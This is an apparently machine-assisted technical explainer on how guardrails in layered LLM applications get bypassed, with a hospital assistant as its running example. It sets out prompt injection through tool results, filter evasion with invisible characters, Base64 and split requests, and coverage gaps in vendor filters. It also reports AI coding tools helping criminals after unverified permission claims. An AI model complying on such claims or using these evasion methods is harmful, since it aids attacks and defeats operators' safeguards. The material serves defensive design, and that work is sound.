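# Guardrail bypass in layered LLM systems: how inconsistent checks arise and how to make them consistent

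## The layers of an LLM application and the checks at each

A guardrail is a run-time check that can block, change or escalate the inputs, outputs or actions of a system built on a large language model (LLM). The policy is the rule that the check enforces. Guardrail bypass happens when something the policy forbids goes through anyway. An attacker may disguise a request well enough to fool a check. A bypass can also happen without any disguise, because most applications apply their policy in several places, the checks in those places receive different information, and a forbidden action can take a route that has no check.

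Those places fall into three layers. The model layer is the language model, the refusals its developer trained into it, and the system prompt, which holds the application builder's standing instructions. The orchestration layer is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, reads its output, dispatches tool calls and, where several LLM agents share a task, passes work between them. The tool layer holds the functions, services and data stores through which the system acts. A tool call is a structured request, normally written by the model, to run a named tool with given arguments. The model only writes text, and the orchestration layer turns some of that text into actions such as opening a database or sending a message.

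*Trustworthy agents* (April 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the system differently, into four layers: the model, the harness (roughly, the orchestration software), the tools and the environment. It warns that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a fault in any of the other three. Different organisations may also own different parts of the system. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats those who deploy an agent and those who supply its tools or harness as separate parties. As a result, there may be no one person who has read all the checks, let alone written them.

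The running example is a hospital assistant that staff use through a chat window. It has three tools, which look up patient records, query the hospital's database and send email. Its one policy is that patient identifiers may not leave the hospital.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a ward clerk asks the assistant to summarise a patient's latest blood results and email the summary, without the patient's name or number, to a specialist at another clinic. The request is legitimate, but it requires the system to handle the patient's identifiers while preparing an email to an outside address.

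The clerk's message first goes through an input filter, a classifier or set of patterns that checks text before it reaches the model. According to the project page of NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a widely used toolkit for such checks, an input check can reject the message, which stops further processing, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. The filter has little to check besides the clerk's words, because the record hasn't been fetched and the email hasn't been written. It can therefore stop a request whose wording shows that it is forbidden, but it can't judge the email that the model will write three steps later. Masking also causes a problem here, because the lookup tool has nothing to search for once the patient's name is hidden.

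Next, the orchestration software combines the system prompt, the conversation and the tool descriptions into one input for the model. No other component receives as much context at once. The model can decline the request or omit the tool call, but it cannot verify the clerk's identity or observe what a tool does with its arguments. A rule in the system prompt also does not guarantee that the model will comply. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that keeps its behavioural limits in a text file and inserts them into the system prompt at every call. Ge classes this as a soft constraint, because it works only as far as the model interprets the text as intended, and recommends hard-coded permission checks where the tools are invoked.

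The model now writes a tool call to look up the record. This is the first definite action, with a tool name and arguments, that a check can inspect before it happens. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a synthesis of twenty-four sources on governing agents, lists three criteria that make a rule a candidate for enforcement at run time. The system must be able to observe the protected event before or at the moment of action, the rule must be precise enough to automate, and an intervention must come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task. A fourth criterion, whether logs or signatures would let someone reconstruct the event later, matters mainly for rules that fail the others. The hospital's rule fails the first criterion at the input filter but meets it at the call that sends the email, provided the check can read the recipient and the full message. A check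 in the orchestration layer can block a call or hold it for a person to approve, but it cannot observe what happens inside the tool, including which rows a database query will return.

The tool layer has those facts, since the database holds the actual rows and the mail server has the actual recipient. These systems usually lack the conversation, and sometimes even the identity of the person asking. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the ranked list of risks by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, part of a non-profit software security foundation, describes an extension that serves one user but connects to the document store through a privileged account with access to everybody's files. The store cannot distinguish between users who reach it through such an account. OWASP advises putting authorisation in the downstream systems instead of letting the LLM decide what is allowed, and Google's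 guidance for app builders, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, gives the same advice. A check at this layer is hard to get around by persuasion, provided it runs before the action takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system and evaluates each one before the system carries it out, so a denied operation never takes effect. A monitor that reads the log afterwards may have the same information, but it is too late to prevent the operation.

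The record then comes back as text and is added to the model's input. A tool result is therefore a channel, a route by which content enters or leaves the system, like the chat window. The filter that checked the clerk's message does not automatically check the record. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists separate checks for retrieved documents and for tool calls, their arguments and their results, and notes that input and output checks are the most common. (Ge describes the same toolkit as unable to intercept tool calls, which does not match NVIDIA's current documentation.) In Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the endpoint that generates chat replies applies input and output checks, but developers have to send tool and retrieval payloads to a second endpoint to validate them. A check on the tool result can mask or drop the text before the model reads it, but cannot determine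 what the model would have done with it.

The model writes the summary and a second tool call to send it. The policy matters most at this step because the call contains an outside address and the text to be sent there. If the check here passes the call, the application sends the email.

Last, the model generates a reply saying that the job is done, and an output filter checks it before the clerk sees it. The filter can block or edit the reply but not the email, which a tool has already sent. The reply may contain nothing to block even if the email was harmful.

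### Why prompt injection resists the usual repair

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older flaw in web applications that use databases. An application with that flaw pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of the command language can change what the command does. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as part of the command.

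In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads people. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. LLMs have no equivalent of SQL's parameterised query because they do not process instructions and data differently. They predict the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark which passages are data, or run a detector for injection attempts. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, which can make successful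 injection less likely but cannot eliminate it.

He proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into making a request on their behalf. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He therefore prefers deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive, but applied strictly it would stop the hospital assistant from looking up records as soon as it opened a letter from outside.

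This argument is based on how the models work, and David C hedges it, saying there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will come. OWASP's 2026 list ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that raw incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but it can't be confirmed from the counts. OWASP's design advice applies either way. It recommends building the surrounding system on the assumption that the boundary around the model's instructions will eventually fail, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

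Ge gives a formal definition that fits this advice. Let f(x, s) be the tool calls an agent makes on input x in system state s. An attacker appends text δ to the input. The injection succeeds if the calls change and at least one of the new ones lies outside the set the agent is authorised to make:

f(x ∥ δ, s) ≠ f(x, s), and some call t in f(x ∥ δ, s) is not in A_auth.

This definition is narrower than the NCSC's usage because it excludes hidden text that only slants the summary of a blood test. It places the harm in a tool call, which software other than the model can inspect. The difficulty is specifying A_auth, since Ge concedes that nobody can list every authorised call in advance for tasks that users describe in ordinary language.

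### Complete mediation

Such a system needs complete mediation, one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They define it this way: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They picture a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard at the door. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which the shared account in OWASP's example makes impossible. Under this principle, designers must be suspicious of any shortcut that remembers an earlier approval instead of checking again, because the authority may have changed since.

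For an LLM system it helps to state the principle in terms of effects, an effect being the change or disclosure that an action produces, whichever tool produces it. Let e be an effect that the policy forbids, and P(e) the set of all paths by which the system could produce it. Write C(p) if a check stands on path p and can stop the action before the effect occurs. Then:

the policy holds for e ⇒ C(p) for every p in P(e).

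Here, a guardrail "holds" if it works even against someone who can choose the path through the application. One unchecked path is enough to break it, however good the checks on the others. Checking every path is necessary but not sufficient, because a check can still give the wrong answer.

*CONTINUITY* (2026) presents a design in which protected actions require a signed permit. Its small software demonstration models a direct alternate path to the protected effect as a negative control. With mediation off, the effect occurs even though every permit mechanism on the normal path works correctly. The demonstration used no LLM, so it illustrates the logic but does not show how often real systems have such a path.

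The hard part in practice is writing down P(e). *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating-system gateway for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its author, who designed the system for mediation and was looking for gaps, first claimed 123 paths, all of them mediated. The author withdrew that claim after a rebuilt test enumerated 59 paths from agent to system and found 43 mediated, about 73 per cent. Complete mediation still held over the host functions and the protocol's tools, but six system-call paths remained ungated, as the paper acknowledges.

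Security proofs for agents tend to assume complete mediation. The theorems in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, assume that the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor. This assumption holds if software executes every call and fetch itself and checks each one first. It fails if retrieval carries memory from one session to the next, or if the agent runs a browser that the monitor does not control, and both are ordinary product features. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted complete mediation among the principles that had "failed to thrive", while least privilege had become a staple of security practice.

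### Misjudgement and missing coverage

A guardrail can fail because it misclassifies an action or because the action never reaches it. The second is a failure of coverage, the share of policy-relevant actions that pass through a given check.

Ge measured misjudgement on a benchmark of 1,081 tool-call samples, in Chinese and machine-translated English. A separate judge model compares each proposed call with the user's original task and decides whether to allow or block it. Five LLM judges caught between 93.0 and 98.5 per cent of the malicious calls that came from prompt injection or poisoned knowledge-base entries. Lightweight classifiers that test whether one text follows from another caught fewer than 10 per cent. The attacks were not tuned against the judges, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. Misjudgement also includes false alarms. Ge calculates that if one call in a hundred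 were an attack, only 22.7 per cent of the best local judge's alarms would be genuine.

Every sample in that test went to a judge, so coverage was complete. Ge suggests that in production, low-risk calls such as read-only file access could skip the judge. This would save time, but the catch rate would then cover only the calls that the judge receives. In the hospital, looking up a record is a read-only call, so it could skip the judge.

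Even a monitor that checks every action can still misjudge some of them. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, checks each call before the tool runs and confirms that any required approval exists, but it does not check whether the human reviewer was right to approve. *Kairos* (2026), which monitors all of an agent's incoming and outgoing traffic, gives a more general reason for misjudgement. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on where its content came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that must answer yes or no immediately will therefore refuse some legitimate actions or allow some attacks.

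The two failures need different repairs. More training examples may improve a classifier's judgement, but if an action can bypass the classifier, developers have to change how the application routes it. The failures also leave different evidence. The check logs a misjudged action as allowed, where an auditor can find it, but it has no entry for an action that bypassed it, so the auditor can't tell from that log that the action happened. Some cases don't fit clearly into either category, such as when a filter receives a whole message in a form it can't read.

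## Encodings and formats that a filter and a model read differently

When a filter receives a whole message in a form it can't read, its coverage looks complete, but the model or a human recipient may read the text in a different form from the one the filter checked.

A filter can miss text that a reader understands even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose the hospital scans outgoing email for patient numbers, using a pattern that matches ten digits in a row. A clerk copies a number from an old PDF, and the copy includes an invisible formatting character between two of the digits. That character interrupts the run of digits, so the pattern doesn't match and the email goes through. The specialist who opens it sees an ordinary patient number because the extra character isn't displayed.

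Trained classifiers have a related weakness in how they split text. Language models and classifiers cut text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and two models with different vocabularies may cut the same sentence in different places. A common word is usually a single token, whose typical meaning the model learned in training. If extra characters appear inside the word, it no longer matches that token, and the tokeniser splits it into fragments, often single letters. A large model can often still recover the word, because it has trained on a huge amount of text, including misspellings, program code and many languages. A small classifier trained on some thousands of labelled prompts, mostly in plain English, may fail to recognise it and give the text the same low score as a harmless prompt.

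Several kinds of input widen this gap. Readers don't notice invisible characters, which have legitimate uses such as controlling how letters join in Persian. Look-alike letters come from different alphabets. Most fonts draw the Latin and the Cyrillic "a" identically, but computers store them as different characters. Encoded text is gibberish to a person, but many LLMs can decode Base64, a standard way to write any data as letters and digits, because it appeared in their training data.

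A classifier may miss a request written plainly in a less common language if it was trained on few examples in that language. Someone can also recast a request as code or structured data, so that each line or field looks harmless and the meaning appears only when the model combines them. Software can strip invisible characters or decode Base64 by fixed rules, but translating Bengali or reconstructing a request from fragments takes interpretation.

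### How much disturbance a model can read through

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured how well models read text altered at the character level, though their aim was to discourage candidates in online exams from pasting questions into a chatbot. They placed an invisible character after every visible one, so the candidate sees a normal question but the chatbot receives text in which "the" has become six tokens.

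Accuracy often fell less sharply than expected. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4 to 88.5 per cent, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6 to 57.5 per cent. With three invisible characters after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6 per cent of the problems and Qwen3-30B almost none. Llama models could hardly handle the disturbed text.

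To separate the effect of broken tokens from that of the added noise, Zhuo and colleagues also fed models clean text split into single characters. Qwen3-32B's score fell only slightly, from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent, but the score of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the family, fell from 58.9 to 24.0 per cent. Many filters are smaller still. Spotting a harmful request may need less understanding than solving a maths problem, so a filter of the same size needn't lose as much. Still, the results suggest that splitting text this way could impair a small filter more than the large model behind it.

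In the same study, with one invisible character per visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in about two thirds of its answers before solving it. When the prompt included an instruction to remove the noise, the model's accuracy in reasoning mode rose from 57.5 to 72.8 per cent. Because the cleaned text appeared in whole words rather than letter by letter, Zhuo and colleagues hypothesise that the model recovers the meaning internally before it writes anything. Signs that some parts of the network attend mainly to the visible characters support this. If they are right, a readable version of the message may first exist inside the model, after the input filter has run.

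The study tested 2025 models on maths problems and did not test any filters. Putting a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem also lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 57.5 to 22.3 per cent. Newer models probably read disturbed text better, and if so, the gap between models and filters will grow unless the filters improve too.

### What the filters miss

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a filter that runs locally, in front of the model. An embedding model with 33 million parameters turns each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier uses those numbers to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The filter blocks the prompt if this probability reaches a threshold, 0.25 by default. The classifier's training set contained 26,000 prompts, half of them harmful.

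The researchers then gave the classifier 100 harmful prompts in Base64, and it caught 7. After they added a step that finds encoded passages, decodes them and marks them as decoded, it caught all 100, and the average score rose from 0.09 to 0.63. Since the prompts and the classifier stayed the same, the whole difference came from the form of the text. The pattern-matching and decoding took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request.

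Decoding did not help the filter catch 60 prompts that split a harmful request into pieces inside a harmless-looking template, because they contained nothing to decode. The filter caught none of them at the threshold of 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues report that at 0.03 it caught all 60, with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts.

That last figure is hard to believe. At the higher threshold, the same classifier had a precision of 95.2 per cent, which means that about one alarm in twenty was false, and a simpler version of it flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless prompts. Any prompt that scores above 0.25 also scores above 0.03, so lowering the threshold can't reduce the number of false alarms. The perfect recall is also doubtful, because the paper reports that most of the restructured prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, where the lower threshold would miss them, yet gives their average score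 as 0.05. The real false-alarm rate at the lower threshold is therefore unknown, but it is probably at least around 5 per cent. At that rate, most alarms would be false in a hospital where nearly every message is legitimate.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest a compromise: apply the lower threshold only to prompts with telltale framing, such as a research or educational purpose. They concede that legitimate prompts use the same phrases. At a teaching hospital, the lower threshold would still apply to much of the day's traffic.

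Another approach uses the protected model as its own guard, so that the guard and the model have the same tokenisation and ability. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the model grade each prompt on a numerical scale, once for harmfulness and once for harmlessness. It ignores the written answer, reads the model's scores for each possible number, and then combines the two grades. The paper compares SelfGrader with other guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its developer's rules, with Llama-3-8B as the protected model.

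For each guard, they report the percentage of jailbreaks that it lets through and the percentage that both get past it and draw a harmful answer from the model. In one test, they inserted symbols that split words into unfamiliar tokens. The averages over six types of jailbreak were as follows:

| Guard | Let through by the guard: ordinary text | Let through by the guard: altered tokens | Harmful answer obtained: ordinary text | Harmful answer obtained: altered tokens |
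|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 90.48% | 9.20% | 6.72% |
| SelfDefend | 43.69% | 43.06% | 6.29% | 3.76% |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 2.18% | 0.11% | 0.36% |

Llama Guard, a safety classifier that Meta built from one of its language models, missed far more jailbreaks once the tokens changed, but fewer jailbreaks succeeded. Most of that fall came from attacks that work up to the request over several turns. Llama Guard let nearly all of these through with or without the token changes, but the share that produced a harmful answer dropped from 22.7 to 4.0 per cent. The protected model must therefore have caused the drop, and it seems to have understood the altered text less well or refused it more often. Across the other five types of attack, the average success rate rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.3 per cent. Altering text to get it past the guard can therefore also make it harder for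 the model to understand. Going by the results of Zhuo and colleagues, this effect should shrink as models get larger.

The share of hand-written jailbreaks that SelfGrader let through rose from 1.3 to 9.1 per cent, but its average stayed steady because it let through a smaller share of multilingual prompts.

The comparison doesn't establish that the shared model produced the good result, because SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to point out the offending part of a prompt, was just as steady. SelfDefend also needed about as much memory as Llama Guard, so size doesn't explain the difference between those two either. When Zhang and colleagues removed the graded examples from SelfGrader's instructions, it let through 70 per cent of ordinary, unaltered jailbreaks. A guard has to be able to read the text, but it also needs a definition of what the policy forbids. SelfGrader blocked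 0.4 per cent of the questions in a medical exam set when given general-purpose examples, and 94 per cent when given examples that put medical advice off limits. The hospital would need to write examples for its own rule about identifiers, which none of these benchmarks covers.

In the same experiments, without the inserted symbols, Llama Guard let through 56 per cent of the hand-written jailbreaks, 84 per cent of the restructured requests and 95 per cent of the multilingual set. How much this matters depends on the model behind the guard. With no guard, the older Vicuna-13B gave harmful answers to 78 per cent of the restructured prompts and 25 per cent of the multilingual ones. Llama-3-8B did so for 10 and 4 per cent respectively, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B for almost none.

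Using the model as its own guard has drawbacks. In the main test, SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds per prompt, nearly as long as the model took to answer. It also needs the model's internal token scores, which application builders who rent a model from a provider may not have access to. A weak model also guards poorly. On Vicuna-13B, SelfGrader let through 55 per cent of the hand-written jailbreaks.

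### Converting the text before checking it

The more general repair is canonicalisation, which means converting equivalent inputs to one standard form before checking them. For text, it can work like this:

1. Decode. Find passages in known encodings, convert them to readable text and record where each came from.
2. Normalise. Remove invisible characters that have no function in the language at hand, and map variants of the same character to one form. Unicode, the international standard for characters, defines a normalisation that turns full-width digits into ordinary ones. It leaves a Cyrillic "a" as it is, so look-alike letters need a separate table, or at least a flag on words that mix alphabets.
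3. Repeat, up to a limit. Decoded text may contain another encoded passage, and normalising may expose one that the decoder missed.
4. Check the form that the model will receive. The orchestration layer joins the user's words to other text and may shorten the result, so the check belongs after that assembly.
5. Reject what remains unresolved, or refer it to a person.

If D stands for decoding and N for normalising, steps 1 to 3 amount to a loop that starts from the original text x₀ = x:

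xᵢ₊₁ = N(D(xᵢ)), stopping when xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ or when i reaches a limit k.

If the text is still changing after k rounds, step 5 applies. The loop also needs a size limit, because a small compressed passage can expand enormously and stall the filter. When the loop runs on the clerk's email, it removes the stray character, which leaves the ten digits next to each other, and the pattern matches.

*Reflex-Guard* tested only the decoding step, with a single encoding. The argument for the other steps is based on how software handles text, and their benefit in front of a current model has not yet been measured.

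In the fourth step, if the filter approves the cleaned copy but the orchestration layer sends the original to the model, the two still read different texts. Sending the model the cleaned copy solves this but changes what the user wrote. A patient's name might lose a character that the records system needs, causing the lookup to fail. A builder could forward the original only when it differs from the cleaned copy in ways known to be harmless, but this requires maintaining a list of such differences for every language the hospital uses.

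### Where conversion fails

Handling legitimate text in many languages is the harder everyday problem. A filter that strips every invisible character will misspell Persian words, and many product names and scientific terms mix alphabets. Even finding encoded passages is difficult. Ahmed and colleagues print a rule for spotting Base64 that looks for any four consecutive characters from its alphabet, which includes all letters and digits, so taken literally it matches the word "blood". Their software presumably uses a stricter rule, but any rule that catches short encoded passages will also decode some ordinary words into nonsense.

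Translating everything into English before checking it would help a classifier that handles little besides English. But the translator is another model that makes mistakes, and the filter would check the translation while the main model reads the original. Rejecting languages that the filter handles badly would be simple but would shut out the people who write in them. Ahmed and colleagues tested mainly English prompts, with Bengali as a preliminary check, so their headline accuracy is weak evidence of performance on a multilingual ward.

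Conversion also fails when the readable text doesn't exist yet. An encrypted passage is unreadable without the key, which may arrive in another document. A tool may also unpack a file long after the input filter has run. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports a case from August 2026 in which filters that scan input as fixed text could miss instructions that the model decrypted later. Rejecting every unreadable passage would prevent this, but would also block digital signatures and many ordinary attachments. The alternative is to repeat the conversion and the check wherever new text appears, including in tool results and in the arguments of the call that sends the email.

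The outgoing side matters most for the hospital's rule, because the model can write identifiers in an encoded form as well as read them. Repeating the conversion there would catch the common encodings. It would not catch a sentence that gives a patient's initials, ward and date of admission, which can identify someone without containing a number or a full name. (An image of the patient's wristband is a separate problem, since it gives a text filter no characters to convert.)

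### What attackers have been typing

The best recent evidence on how often attackers use these encodings and formats is Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected logs of prompts that criminals and other hackers had typed into AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the logs. Most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

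Some users said that they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty. One operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to send millions of old addresses a message presented as an account update. The model at first called this "phishing-adjacent", but dropped its objection when he said that the recipients were former users of his own site, a claim it had not verified. Another user stored a note in the assistant's long-term memory saying that all targets were approved in advance, so he didn't have to repeat the claim in each session.

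The Hephaestus toolkit, which automates break-ins, comes closest to a change of format. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents and worded the instructions with neutral verbs. No single request resembled an attack, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. Canonicalisation would not change these requests, because every word is already in its standard form.

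Someone who reads only the summary of the logs will think the models were slightly weaker than they were. In several sessions the model asked for proof of authorisation or refused outright. One user whose requests were refused switched to a model without safety training, which did the work. The model also resisted helping a man build tools to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had given him the basic version.

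The hackers' chat logs aren't a representative sample. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed the files online by accident, so careful operators are probably missing. Most of the models were closed commercial ones. The logs also show people instructing their own assistants. An outsider who plants text in a document for someone else's assistant can't argue with the model when it refuses, and may need to hide the text from the person who opens the document. Invisible characters and encodings are more useful to such an attacker, but these logs can't show how often attackers use them this way.

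Encoding may still work even though it is absent from the logs. People have little reason to disguise a request if a plain lie gets it through, and they might start if models became harder to deceive. For now, though, judging by the logs, a builder who fixes the decoding seems to fix a less common problem than unverified permission. If a clerk types that the patient has agreed to the disclosure, every filter can read the text, but checking the claim would require the hospital's consent records, which the input filter doesn't have.

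## Images, files and tool results that a text filter misses

If the hospital's assistant accepts photographs, a clerk can send it a picture of a patient's wristband, and the input filter never receives the name and number on it. The assistant may also take dictation, open attachments and fetch letters. Each of these channels needs its own check or a reliable conversion into something an existing check can read.

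The table below lists ten common channels. Stored memory is text that an assistant keeps between sessions. A structured output field is a named slot, such as a recipient or an appointment date, that another program reads. The middle column describes the usual arrangement, though products differ.

| Channel | Check that normally reads it | What conversion to plain text loses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Input and output filters | Little |
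| Image | An image classifier, if the builder has enabled one | Faces, diagrams, layout, illegible handwriting |
| Speech | A text filter, working from a transcript | Tone, overlapping voices, misheard names |
| Uploaded file | A text filter, after software extracts the text | Embedded pictures, sometimes comments and hidden sheets |
| Retrieved document | Often none | Its source, and the text around the passage |
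| Tool result | Often none | Field names, images, the system that supplied it |
| Stored memory | At most the filter that read it when it first arrived | Who wrote it, and when |
| Tool argument | Often only a check of its format | The field it belongs to, and its destination |
| Link | Sometimes a reputation check on the address | The content of the page, which can change later |
| Structured output field | A format check, sometimes the output filter | The field's name, and what the next program does with it |

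Conversion often removes the record of where content came from. Once the orchestration layer has pasted a letter, a stored note and a clerk's question into one input, a filter that receives only the combined text can't apply a stricter rule to the letter.

### Pictures and recordings

Models that accept images generally process them without first converting them to text. Typically, software cuts the picture into small squares, and an encoder, a neural network trained for the task, turns each square into a list of numbers. The model receives these numbers alongside the ones that represent the typed words. It can then answer a question about the wristband even though the system never had a transcript of it.

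A text filter in front of that model may receive only the typed message, which leaves the picture unchecked. Alternatively, the orchestration layer may run text recognition on the picture and pass the filter whatever words it finds. Let c be the picture, T(c) the recognised text and g the filter's decision. The model responds to c, but the filter returns g(T(c)). For any two pictures:

if T(c₁) = T(c₂), then g(T(c₁)) = g(T(c₂)).

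This holds no matter how good g is. A photo of a wristband at an awkward angle and a photo of an empty corridor may both produce no text, so the filter has to pass both or block both, even though the model may still be able to read the wristband. More training for the filter wouldn't help, so the builder has to improve the recognition step or use a filter that accepts pictures.

In older speech systems, the filter and the model both work from a speech recogniser's transcript, so they miss the same information, such as tone of voice. Some newer models take the recording directly, while the filter works from a transcript made by a separate recogniser. If that recogniser drops two digits of a patient number, the filter checks an incomplete number, but the model receives the full one in the recording.

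A filter that accepts images can also fail if it judges them separately from the accompanying text. A portrait is harmless, and so is the question "Which ward is she on?", but a user who sends both is asking the assistant to identify a patient from her face.

AWS demonstrated its image filter on its news blog with two requests about getting around corporate network security. One was entirely typed, and the other combined a diagram with a short typed question. With the misconduct filter at its highest setting, the guardrail intervened in both cases and returned the same confidence. AWS chose this single pair, and the second request also included text, so the demonstration is weak evidence about detection rates. Estimating those rates would require running a large set of requests through the same guardrail and model, with each request prepared as text, image and recording.

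### What comes back from a tool

A text filter can also miss ordinary text that a tool returns. Suppose the clerk types "Summarise the referral letter that came in this morning", and the letter contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the patient's file elsewhere. The input filter correctly finds nothing wrong with the clerk's request. After the lookup tool returns the letter, the orchestration layer adds it to the input and calls the model again. The filter may run on this second call too, but it checks the letter only if the builder's settings or the provider's defaults include that part of the input.

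By default, Microsoft's chat interface checks the user's latest message for harmful content, according to the company's May 2026 documentation. To have a retrieved document checked for hidden instructions, the builder must enclose it in a delimiter and turn on a separate detector. AWS uses tags in a similar way for one method of calling models on Bedrock, its model-hosting service. With that method, the prompt-attack filter evaluates only text tagged as user input and filters nothing if there are no tags, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (April 2026).

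AWS provides the tags because a filter that checked everything might block the builder's own instructions. A system prompt that gives the model a role looks much like an attacker's attempt to give it a different one. But if the builder tags only the clerk's message, the filter also skips the fetched letter, which is the least trustworthy text in the input.

Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, tested a similar case for Datadog, a monitoring company, using Datadog's own guardrail product. A user asked an agent to summarise a GitHub issue that contained an instruction to fetch a dummy credential and include it in the reply. Matsuzaki turned blocking off to see what each check would flag as the attack proceeded. The check on the user's request correctly classified it as safe, so it didn't catch the attack. The check on the tool result flagged an injection, and later checks flagged the call for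 the credential, the credential itself and the final answer.

The test showed that the tool result was the first point at which a check could have found the instruction. It used only one, bluntly worded instruction, so it can't show how often the product would miss a subtler one.

### What three providers' filters inspect

AWS sells Bedrock Guardrails, Google Cloud sells Model Armor, and Microsoft includes guardrails in Foundry, its platform for deploying models and agents. The comparison below draws on AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (September 2026; PII is personally identifiable information) and *Block harmful images with content filters* (July 2026); Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* (2026) and guide to Model Armor's integrations (August 2026); and Microsoft's overview (June 2026) and May instructions.

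| Content | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | Personal-data filter skips them | Checked in some integrations, including Google's own tool servers | Checked for agents only, in preview |
| Tool results | Personal-data filter skips them | Checked in some integrations, including web search results | Checked for agents only, in preview |
| Images | Harmful-content filter, if enabled; personal-data filter reads text only | Direct interface only | Default guardrail applies, even if a request names another |
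| Audio | Content filters described for text and images | Not supported | Audio models such as Whisper excluded |

On AWS, the personal-data filter could do the opposite of what the hospital's rule requires. The filter recognises names and UK National Health Service numbers and can replace them with placeholders in the model's reply, but it doesn't evaluate tool arguments, such as the email. The clerk, who is allowed to know the patient's name, would see a placeholder, while the specialist outside the hospital would receive the full name.

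Enabling AWS's image filter wouldn't catch personal data in images, because its categories cover material such as hate, violence and prompt attacks. It also evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image, fewer than many scanned letters contain. AWS's sample configuration applies image filtering to four of the six categories and leaves misconduct and prompt attacks to the text filter, so a builder who copies it won't catch instructions hidden in a picture.

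Model Armor can check images for personal data, but only through its direct interface, which reports what it finds and leaves the blocking to the application. The ready-made integrations can block, but they read only text, except for one that also reads documents. Model Armor doesn't screen images inside files, so it would miss a scanned letter pasted into a Word document.

Model Armor also doesn't accept text and an image in the same request, although people asking about a photograph usually send both together. An application can submit them separately, but then no check covers the photograph and the question together. If the application sends an image to a region without image screening, Model Armor returns a failure. An application that treats this failure as a clean result fails open, meaning that it allows content when the check fails.

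Microsoft's tool checks apply only to agents built in Foundry's own agent service. A guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail scans what users type and receive for violence, but not tool calls or tool responses.

The same guardrail can check different content depending on which software calls it. For example, agentgateway, which routes traffic between applications and models, can send requests to an AWS guardrail. As of September 2026, it included tool results by default, but tool arguments only if the builder added them.

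### Labelling content by origin

Labels can preserve the information about origin that conversion to text removes. Red Hat recommends labeling every retrieved passage with its source and a trust level, such as "untrusted external" or "curated policy". A filter can then treat the letter more strictly than the system prompt, and software can refuse an email call that depends on untrusted content. The labels have to carry over to every summary, translation and stored note. Giving a summary of trusted and untrusted documents the lower trust level is cautious, but in a long conversation this soon makes almost everything untrusted.

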